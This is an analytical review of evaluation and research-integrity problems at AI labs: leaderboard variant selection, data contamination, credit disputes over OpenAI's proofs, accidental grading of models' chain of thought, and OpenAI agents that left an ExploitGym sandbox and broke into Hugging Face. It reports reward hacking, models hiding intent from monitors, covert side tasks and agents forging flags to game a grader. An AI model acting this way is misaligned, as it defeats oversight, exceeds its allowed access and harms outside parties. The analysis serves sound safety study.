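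*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on LMArena's side of the dispute, argues that variants usually differ in quality as well as in luck, and that "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". This is a good defence of private testing as long as the lab then releases the variant that scored best.

Luck probably explains little of Maverick's fall in the rankings. In Cohere's two experiments, neighbouring models stood about four points apart. If the spacing near Llama 4 was similar, a fall of 30 places would amount to roughly 120 points, about nine times what luck would add to the best of 27 variants at 3,000 votes each. Voters preferred the experimental version, so its score may have been fairly accurate, but the public couldn't download that version.

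### Votes as training data

Labs that test models on LMArena also collect the questions its users ask. Based on each company's share of battles, Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had together received an estimated 29.7%.

LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the total and that the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and adding them to its open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that big labs submit more models because they build more, and that it shows the best models more often to please users. In its view, every lab has the same right to test privately, although The Decoder reports that it acknowledged its support might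 vary.

To measure how much training on LMArena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of LMArena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions taken from LMArena, with an OpenAI model as the judge.

| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
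|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the leaderboard. The researchers note that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with LMArena's. But that correlation comes from comparing existing models, and it might not hold for a model trained on this kind of question. The experiment makes a real advantage likely but doesn't establish its size.

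LMArena doesn't regard such an advantage as a fault. It wrote that if access to the data helps labs build models that millions of people prefer, "that's a positive thing". The MMLU column is the best reason to doubt this, because the models got much better at LMArena's kind of question but no better at general knowledge. Repeated questions may also raise scores, since 7.3% of the questions that Cohere received through the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

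### How the rules have changed

LMArena maintained that it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the experimental Maverick, which ranked second on the leaderboard although Meta had not released it. Under a policy LMArena (2025) issued on 27 May, if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score counted as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and release all the votes behind the leaderboard.

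Arena's April 2026 rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, deal more directly with what Meta did. A lab can get a score listed before a model's general release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Any score that began in anonymous testing is now preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, regardless of how many variants the lab tried. The rules no longer specify how many votes are enough.

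New votes remove the luck completely only if Arena discards the old ones. If Arena pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about three-fifths of the excess due to luck remains.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every private score and limiting private models, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither measure. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the undated and apparently newer text, still allows several private variants without stating a maximum. Their results go only to the lab, so leaderboard readers can't tell how many versions a lab tested.

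### Contamination and favourable tests

Contamination, the presence of test samples in training data, can inflate a lab's score even if the lab tests only one version, once. Beebom's *Meta Under Fire for Manipulating Llama 4 Benchmark* describes a study that found more than half of the test samples from key benchmarks in the training data of Llama 1, an earlier Meta model. The affected benchmarks included MMLU and HumanEval, which tests programming.

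Such overlap doesn't prove intent, since labs train on huge collections of web pages and people post benchmark questions online. It also doesn't show how many points the model gained. Repeating the test doesn't help, because a model that has memorised the answers will do well every time. The lab has to search the training data for the questions or test the model on new ones.

The other cause is the choice of test conditions. When Artificial Analysis first scored Llama 4 on multiple-choice questions, it did not accept answers in the form "The best answer is A". Once it did, Scout's score on its index rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50, though neither model had changed, as The Decoder reported. Here an independent tester was correcting a rule that had lowered Scout's score, but a lab that runs its own tests could keep whichever rule gives its model the higher score.

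A lab can also choose an easier test. Meta advertised that Scout could handle 10 million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, based partly on "needle in a haystack" tests, in which a model must find a planted fact in a long document. Interconnects noted that a good long-text model must pass these tests, but that passing them is not enough. On the website Fiction.live's test of questions about the plots of long stories, Scout got 15.6% right at 120,000 tokens, Maverick 28.1%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. Meta may have reported its own tests accurately, but they showed little about how well Scout understood a long text.

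### How to report a score in 2026

A lab can deal with all three problems in one short paragraph beside the score. Suppose a company announces that its new model answered 71% of 500 questions correctly. It should print the margin of error, which is about four points either way for that many questions. It should name the exact version tested and confirm that customers will get the same one. It should also say how many variants and runs it tried, and report the average of the runs instead of the best.

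If the company picked the model from 12 variants, it should have chosen it with a separate set of questions and kept the 500 for a single final test. Otherwise it should publish all 12 scores. To rule out contamination, it could use questions that someone outside the company wrote after the training data was collected and then kept private. If it uses an older public benchmark, it should search the training data for the questions and report a second score that excludes any it finds.

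Test conditions matter more now that many models work as agents, with tools and hours of computing time. The company should state the instructions, tools, number of attempts, time limit, cost per question and marking rule, and it should test rival models under the same conditions. It should also say whether anyone read the transcripts, since models sometimes cheat on tests. Ideally, an outside tester would hold the questions and run the final test.

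Meta launched its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 with scores close to those of its leading rivals. Kahn recalled the Llama 4 affair and wrote that Meta seemed to be competitive again if independent experts could confirm the results. Outside tests were harder to run on Muse Spark than on Llama 4 because Meta had not released it for download, and at launch most people could use it only through Meta's app and website.

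## OpenAI's mathematical results and missing credit

Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model that wrote it, so proofs are easier to trust than benchmark scores. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released proofs of ten new results. The proofs are correct, but a dispute over credit followed. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused the company of misconduct for presenting an argument from his 2016 paper as new. Others objected to OpenAI's claim that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. In September, after OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, two mathematicians questioned whether its models had learned from their unpublished work.

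### The ten results

An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model at the time, found the arguments, which range from geometry to the theory of computation. OpenAI's announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. Staff used the same model to turn the arguments into a 249-page paper. The model then translated each proof into Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reported that the Lean files leave no step unproved.

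Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. That number would help readers judge how often the model succeeds, but it doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. Leaderboard scores are different, because a lab can inflate them by choosing the best of many attempts.

### Packing balls in high dimensions

One result concerns the largest fraction of space that equal balls can fill without overlapping. In three dimensions it is about 74%, the density of oranges in a grocer's stack. Mathematicians ask the same question in d dimensions, where a ball is the set of points within a fixed distance of a centre. Nobody knows the best packing when d is very large, so mathematicians prove upper bounds on its density.

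The best general upper bound had been roughly 2^(−0.5991d) since 1978. OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science* lowers it to roughly 2^(−0.6044d). The improvement compounds with each dimension, so in 1,000 dimensions the new bound is about 40 times lower, ignoring smaller corrections.

The proof builds on a method named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies. Give the balls radius ½, so that their centres are at least 1 apart. Choose a function f that is zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more, and whose Fourier transform f̂ (its breakdown into waves) is never negative. Now add up f over all pairs of centres, counting each centre paired with itself. Pairs of different centres add nothing positive, so the total is at most f(0) per ball. A second calculation, using f̂, shows that the total per ball is at least f̂(0) times the number of balls per unit of volume.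 Together they give

density ≤ V × f(0) / f̂(0)

where V is the volume of one ball. Every suitable f gives a valid ceiling, and Astra worked out how low the best f can push it in high dimensions.

To do so it used the Mellin transform, which turns a function g of distance r into a function of a new variable z:

M_g(z) = ∫₀^∞ g(r) r^(z−1) dr

Taking the Fourier transform of g then has a simple effect. It replaces z with d − z and multiplies by a known factor, written with the gamma function Γ, an extension of the factorial:

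M_ĝ(z) = π^(d/2 − z) × Γ(z/2) / Γ((d − z)/2) × M_g(d − z)

Miller and Cohn had published the same formula in 2016 and applied it to the same family of functions. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) praised the new result but complained that OpenAI had presented this step as its first new idea. He was referring to OpenAI's *How the Ideas Came Together*, a model-written account of how Astra reached the proofs. It introduces the Mellin transform after describing a first approach that failed, so a reader could easily mistake the step for Astra's own discovery. Miller wrote that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned his 2016 paper as the first result.

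The missing reference is a real fault, but less serious than it sounds. The formula is older than 2016. Miller and Cohn cited a textbook for the calculation, and OpenAI's paper likewise calls it standard and cites reference works. Miller and Cohn added the formula's application to Cohn–Elkies functions. They used it to study the best functions in 8 and 24 dimensions, while Astra used it to prove a limit for very high dimensions.

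OpenAI's paper gives more credit elsewhere. Its chapter on packing cites 24 works, including two others that Miller co-wrote. It also credits Cohn and four colleagues with conjecturing in 2020 the exact rate that Astra proved.

### A group that is not sofic

In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, like the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. Many groups are infinite. A group is sofic if shuffles of a large enough finite deck can imitate any finite part of it as closely as one likes. The imitation assigns a shuffle to each operation. Doing the shuffles for two operations in turn must give nearly the same order of cards as the shuffle for the combined operation, and the shuffle for any operation except the one that changes nothing must move almost every card.

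Mikhail Gromov introduced the idea in 1999, and Benjamin Weiss later asked whether every countable group is sofic. For more than 25 years, nobody knew of one that wasn't, according to the Rényi Institute in Budapest (2026).

Astra constructed a group that is not sofic. Its proof assumes that the group is sofic and uses two earlier theorems to derive a contradiction. In 2016 Gábor Kun of the Rényi Institute proved that the finite imitations of groups with a kind of rigidity called property (T) split, after negligible changes, into well-connected networks called expanders. In 2019 Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology considered imitations that form a single expander. They showed that if a second group's operations commute with those of the first (the order makes no difference), then every finite part of the second group occurs exactly inside some finite group.

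Kun's theorem yields many expanders, but the Kun–Thom theorem needs a single one. Astra found a way to match the expanders and extract one usable expander from them. Astra had also built its group to contain a suitable copy of Thompson's group V, an infinite group that violates the Kun–Thom condition. Astra's group therefore can't be sofic.

Here the paper gave proper credit. The Rényi Institute, which had good reason to notice an omission, wrote that the manuscript explicitly identifies the two theorems as its principal inputs. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". By 20 August, he and Kun had written their own paper on non-sofic groups, which MathWorld lists.

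### What the announcement left out

The announcement said that all ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Read literally, this is defensible for both results above, since nobody had found a non-sofic group and the packing exponent had not changed since 1978. But most readers would conclude that research had stalled, even though OpenAI's own paper relied on a theorem only seven years old.

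Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, made this objection in Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas and blamed a "big PR machine" for the overstatement. OpenAI later corrected the wording.

Miller went much further, telling the magazine that OpenAI was ignoring earlier work "in a deliberate way", that the problem seemed "completely systematic", and that it pointed to research misconduct. OpenAI answered that it was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians" and would make small updates to the paper.

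Miller's written statement of 3 August doesn't support such a strong charge. He had stopped reading after the second page, so he was inferring a pattern from very few examples. He suggested that OpenAI had been careless or that its model could not trace its sources, neither of which would be deliberate, and said he would like to believe the second. On 16 August he added that OpenAI had still not replied.

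### Plagiarism by way of a model

Under the federal definition, plagiarism is misconduct only if a person commits it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If a model reproduces an idea, whether there was misconduct depends on what the people who published its output knew.

It isn't clear that anyone took the idea from Miller. His paper is free online and Astra had probably trained on it, but the model could also have started from the textbook formula and found the same use for it. OpenAI has the training data and Astra's original chain of thought, so it may be able to find out. The answer matters less for the citation, because mathematicians are expected to cite earlier work once they know of it, even if they rediscovered it.

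Whoever signs a paper is responsible for searching the literature, and OpenAI signed this one. The company accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness but made no similar promise about their originality. Its announcement discussed attribution only to argue that nobody should claim human authorship of an AI-generated proof. A language model may have absorbed an idea in training with no reliable record of the source, which a human author can often remember, so a lab that publishes a model's proofs needs to search more carefully than most authors do.

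On the public evidence, the missing citation was sloppy. The long reference list suggests that OpenAI looked for earlier work and missed some, so the omission is hard to call indifference to a known risk. To find misconduct, an agency would also have to find a significant departure from accepted practice, and mathematicians often add a missed reference when they revise a paper.

The announcement is harder to excuse, because the paper released with it described the recent work. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making the results sound impressive, which may have influenced the wording. But Fournier-Facio's remark is an outsider's opinion, and no internal message has surfaced to show why the company chose that wording.

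### The Erdős problems and what OpenAI changed

OpenAI already had good reason to be careful about claiming novelty. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that the model had only found existing published solutions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main online list of Erdős problems, pointed out the mistake within days, and Weil deleted the post.

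That episode also weakens Miller's second explanation. In 2025, GPT-5 had been good at finding relevant papers, and the error was in how Weil described them. OpenAI could have given a model each key step of the August proofs and asked it to look for earlier uses.

OpenAI did become more careful about correctness. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), it published attempts at a set of research problems and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May it announced a disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. This time it consulted outside mathematicians, and Bloom was among those who verified the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not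 invent something fundamentally new".

The August release added machine-checked proofs of all ten results, but the announcement mentioned no outside reviewers. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but OpenAI needed specialists to check whether someone else had the idea first. It cited both Cohn and Miller, and either could probably have spotted the omission before publication.

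### Unpublished work and private chats

A literature search can't establish who deserves credit for an unpublished idea. Thom and a colleague had talked to ChatGPT for months about the problem of matching expanders. After the August announcement, he asked OpenAI whether those chats had entered its training data and whether Astra could have accessed them. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), a researcher replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom later called the answer dishonest, arguing that it addressed only direct access. He was also surprised that Astra had used his approach when most researchers favoured another. He does not claim to have proof and has asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial.

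Thom spoke out after a similar dispute in September. OpenAI announced on 8 September a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that the company said it started work on 1 September. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to work on the same problem. Bubeck said the proof came together over a weekend. Scientific American (2026) reported Buckmaster's claim that news of the pair's result had already reached the company by then. Bubeck denied using their prompts or proofs to prompt OpenAI's models.

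Buckmaster says Bubeck would not tell him whether the model had trained on user data. Smithsonian magazine reports that OpenAI said publicly that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system, even through training. But according to Notebookcheck, the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Both statements could be true if that data came from sessions before those two months. If a lab learned an unpublished idea this way and then published it without credit, the federal definition could apply, since it does not require the idea to have been published before.

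OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize for the Navier–Stokes problem. Buckmaster credited much of his own progress to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

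## Training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI that exposed models' reasoning to grading

Outsiders cannot see most of the mistakes labs make while training a model, but Anthropic reported one in April 2026 and OpenAI reported a similar one in May. During reinforcement learning, both labs had accidentally shown graders the models' chain of thought, so a model could gain or lose reward for what it wrote while reasoning. The error affected about 8% of training episodes (each a single attempt at a task) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and about 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little harm, while Anthropic said it did not know.

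### Why labs avoid grading the reasoning

During reinforcement learning, models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a model partly written software and told it to make the code pass all the unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works. They used another model, GPT-4o, to monitor it for cheating. The first model's reasoning was often blunt, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read that reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions.

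The researchers then lowered the reward whenever the reasoning set off the monitor. The model cheated less and finished more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained. In one example, a model trained without the penalty wrote that it would skip every test, and then did so. A penalised model wrote several paragraphs of ordinary-looking analysis and then replaced a failing check with a line that did nothing.

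In the penalty experiment, the monitor could read only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also saw the code might have caught that edit. But the reasoning was no longer useful as evidence, because a model with bad intentions could have learned not to write them down.

OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning of frontier models. It suggested that a separate model could summarise the reasoning if the raw text was unfit for customers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described the ability to read a model's reasoning as useful but fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions might damage it.

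### Three episodes at Anthropic

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, describes three episodes in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is short for chain of thought). In the earliest, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, to grading, apparently because it had not decided whether to avoid doing so. The problem came up while METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4. METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood one another about training methods that could make reasoning harder to monitor. METR had more access than most outsiders get, since Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

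In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The company then reported two breaches of that practice in its next Opus model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, published in February, disclosed a technical error that let the reward depend on the model's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. The affected episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a topic related to misuse. They may matter more than their small share suggests, because late training may have more influence on the finished model and a grader is more likely to penalize alarming reasoning when the subject is misuse.

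Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview disclosed a much bigger error. Some training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises, had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. In some cases that code included preference models, which score answers by predicting how much people would like them. The error affected only office work, a small set of science and engineering problems, and tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen.

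The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic gave no separate share for those two models, but Redwood applies the 8% figure to all three. Either way, Anthropic had missed an error that was probably far larger than the one it reported in the February system card.

There may be other cases. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes the heading "Exposing the Chain of Thought Reasoning To Grading Pressure Quite a Lot".

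### Did the error change Anthropic's models?

Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The model did just as well at mathematics when researchers replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it was probably not encoding hidden information in its choice of words. However, this test can't detect anything the model didn't write down.

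The SHADE-Arena test is more relevant to this concern. Researchers ask a model to do an ordinary job and also complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the success rate on long stretches of reasoning was 3.8%, up from about zero in earlier models. Anthropic called this a "modest but notable" change in the model's ability to control what it writes.

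In February, Anthropic offered two possible explanations for Opus 4.6's silence: the company starts training each new model on reasoning written by earlier ones, and Opus 4.6 sometimes reasons in its visible answer instead. The system card didn't mention the 8% error, which is now a third possible explanation. These scores alone can't distinguish between the three, so the drop from 74% to 26% is weak evidence that the error was the cause.

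Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model gives a complete account of its reasoning, so its safety case for Mythos Preview makes the weaker claim that the model can't carry out a long chain of steps on a topic without that topic appearing in the text. Redwood thinks that training on reasoning mostly changes what a model mentions and does little to improve its ability to reason without writing. If so, the training error weakened researchers' evidence about the model's aims more than it reduced their chances of catching a complicated plot.

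### Redwood's criticism and the size of an audit

Redwood Research objected mainly that Anthropic had repeated the mistake. It argued that after the small error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its development process so that no grader could see reasoning again. It guessed that many teams were writing training environments separately and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Redwood called its own guess wild speculation, and Anthropic's public account neither confirms nor refutes it. Redwood also thanked Anthropic for its openness and said the episodes did not represent the company's safety work in general, because preserving readable reasoning had not been a top priority there.

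Redwood suggested a simple audit, in which someone reads 100 random examples of exactly what the graders received. If a fault affects a share p of episodes, and the auditor picks n of them at random, the chance of missing it altogether is

(1 − p)^n

With the 8% error, the chance that 100 randomly chosen examples include no faulty ones is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. An auditor who overlooked half the faulty examples in a sample that size would still miss the error only about 1.7% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects a fraction p of examples, the auditor needs to check n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) randomly chosen examples.

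| Model and error | Share of episodes | Chance that 100 random samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, long reports on misuse | 0.01% | 99% | about 30,000 |

The last row slightly understates the sample needed, since Anthropic put the share below 0.01%. No auditor is going to read 30,000 transcripts to find one fault. But all the episodes in that row involved one kind of request, so a much smaller sample might have been enough if it had included a few episodes from every kind of task and extra ones from the end of training. Redwood also suggested paying special attention to the most influential parts of training.

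The calculation holds only if the inspector knows what to look for. An inspector who thinks graders are allowed to see the reasoning will find nothing wrong, however many samples they check, and this was a real possibility at Anthropic after the confusion over Opus 4. A lab may also have no representative set of episodes to sample until it has trained a full model in its new environments. Redwood conceded this, but pointed out that an audit of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 could still have protected Mythos Preview.

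Labs can automate much of this work. Redwood proposed taking recorded episodes, changing only the reasoning, and running the grader again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the grader must be reading the reasoning. A lab could run this check on many episodes, including rare kinds. The check would still miss a grader that receives the reasoning but rarely changes its score in response, so the lab should also inspect the grader's input directly.

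### OpenAI's disclosure

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write down their intent to misbehave, and Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff worked hard to keep it that way. Shortly afterwards, in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood's praise had been reasonable given what it knew, but it couldn't inspect OpenAI's training code, and a lab that has reported no errors may not have looked for them.

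OpenAI built a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and ran it over past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the scan showed that some language models used as graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes. Redwood Research could not tell whether that was a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or of one portion. The figure is lower than Anthropic's 8%, but the percentages don't show how many episodes were affected or how much the exposed reasoning influenced the grades. OpenAI's smaller share could still represent more episodes if its training run was much larger.

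### What OpenAI's tests rule out

OpenAI went further than Anthropic in testing for harm. It compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measurable difference in the rewards they gave. It also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can work out what a model is doing from its reasoning. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. (*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced OpenAI's tests of monitorability.) OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

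Together these results make a large effect unlikely. If the graders had heavily penalized suspicious reasoning, or the models had broadly stopped explaining themselves, at least one of the measurements should have changed. The retraining is the strongest evidence because it compares versions of the same model instead of relying on a trend within one run.

OpenAI also ran experiments to find out how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one graded the reasoning in more samples than OpenAI had accidentally graded for any released model, and the properties OpenAI examined, including how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood Research found this evidence compelling for the properties tested, but a model might learn to drop a rare admission much faster than it learns to sound more confident.

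### What they can't rule out

Redwood illustrated the gap with a hypothetical case. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the episodes with the faulty grader, and the grader lowered the reward only in those. Since 1.5% of episodes had the faulty grader, this would affect 15 episodes in every million, and the average reward would barely change. The model might learn to stop mentioning that desire but still explain everything else, in which case its monitorability score wouldn't change either.

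The comparison of graders isn't sensitive enough to rule out a small effect of the reasoning on grades. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions were worded slightly differently. If a change of wording alone makes graders disagree 3% of the time, a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning could easily go unnoticed.

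An effect that small might still matter in a very large training run. Redwood Research guessed that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning changed the grader's verdict 1% of the time in 1.5% of episodes, that would have affected up to 1.5 billion tokens (1% × 1.5% × 10 trillion). Redwood wrote that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. OpenAI knows the real amount but treats it as commercially sensitive.

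Redwood asked for a measurement that would narrow the uncertainty: the average difference between the rewards given with and without the reasoning, divided by the normal spread of rewards during training. This would show how much of the reward came from the reasoning. Researchers could then test a model whose reasoning was deliberately graded under the same pressure. They would need to look for rare admissions in its reasoning as well as general clarity.

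Redwood's reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that the training had led the models to suppress concerning statements, such as mentions of misaligned goals. The reviewer also wrote that OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. Both figures are one informed person's judgements, and they concern different dangers. A model that no longer mentions a bad aim in passing may still reveal a harmful plan when it has to work through the steps, so a monitor could catch the act even if researchers had seen no earlier warning.

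### How much to trust the company

Readers who assume that OpenAI privately checked the remaining possibilities will find its conclusion very reasonable, but those who count only the published evidence will be somewhat less satisfied. OpenAI's staff say in several places that something is fine without showing why. For example, they told Redwood Research that the invented case about power-seeking was unlikely, but could not share their reasons. Redwood wrote that OpenAI's post would be "absolutely not convincing" if the company had chosen its evidence to reassure the public.

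The middle position seems fairest. OpenAI searched for the error, published it and showed Redwood an early draft. When the reviewer complained that crucial information was missing, staff added answers to the most important questions. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was selecting evidence to mislead. However, the company had an interest in finding that its released models were unharmed, and Redwood reviewed a written account, with some discussion, instead of the training logs. Redwood also said it would like to do more such reviews, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the labs, but its criticism of both companies was specific and easy to check against their own statements.

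Other training practices may threaten readable reasoning more than accidental grading does. Redwood pointed out that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which can pass on bad habits, and that rewarding good-looking answers can also change the reasoning. OpenAI's later *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports this concern. It found that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning, while better basic prediction and some design changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down. OpenAI called both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expected models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

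### Sloppy work and the cost of fixing it

Based on public evidence, none of this is research misconduct under the federal definition. The February system card for Opus 4.6 gave an incomplete account of how much reasoning Anthropic had exposed to grading, but no public evidence shows that the company knew this at the time. Anthropic corrected the record itself two months later.

"Sloppy" fits both companies better, because they had stated a sensible rule and failed to check that their own code followed it. OpenAI had less excuse for not knowing the danger, since it had published the experiment on penalised reasoning more than a year before its disclosure. But it could know that grading reasoning is harmful without knowing that a particular grader could read it.

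Anthropic comes closer to recklessness, because it had found a small error in Opus 4.6's training before it reported a larger one in the same model. Staff would have been reckless in the sense used here if they suspected after the small error that other environments had the same fault, and trained Mythos Preview without checking. Anthropic hasn't said in its reports when it discovered either error or what it checked in between, so outsiders can't tell whether that happened.

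Redwood Research estimated that a few person-hours should have been enough to notice the large error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that caught most faulty environments before training. These are outsiders' estimates, and a real system would need upkeep as teams added new tasks, but even ten times as much work would be little for a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic wrote that the errors in its processes showed a level of rigour that would be inadequate for more capable models.

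Repairing a trained model is harder than fixing the code. Retraining takes time and computing power, and OpenAI retrained only one of the two GPT-5.4 models. The effects may also outlast the model, because both companies use text from older models to train newer ones. Anthropic traces these inherited effects to early models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

A newer method may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training substantially restored readable reasoning in models that researchers had deliberately damaged, including some they had trained directly against a monitor. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so the model isn't given a particular monitor to evade. But the researchers knew what damage they had done, while Anthropic and OpenAI would have to find out what, if anything, their models had learned to leave out.

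## OpenAI's tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents described what they were doing in their chain of thought, but OpenAI was not monitoring it during these tests. Staff had already noticed unexpected agent activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. They let the tests continue after the June alert and restarted them two days after the July alert. OpenAI has since admitted it should have responded sooner.

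### Flaws in the test itself

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, a model must attack a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now publicly available, and on a more capable research model that it never meant to release. In its first announcement of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to estimate its models' maximum capabilities.

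Testing a model with its refusal safeguards off is reasonable, because if the model refuses every task, the lab learns nothing about what it could do for someone who got round them. But the sandbox then becomes the main protection for people outside the lab, so the lab has to take any sign of a leak seriously.

ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and estimated that in 30–40% of cases no attack through the specified weakness can work, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident identifies 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents stuck on unsolved tasks kept looking for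 other ways to pass, and OpenAI had given some of these agents far more reasoning time than its customers get.

The scoring was weak too. OpenAI wanted to test whether a model could carry out the attack itself, but its grader checked only the flag. Agents worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, and METR believes they could have submitted these for a perfect score. Many kept going because they had read ExploitGym's paper and expected a stricter check. They went to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. Even if every agent had stayed in its sandbox, the test could have made the models look much better at hacking than they were.

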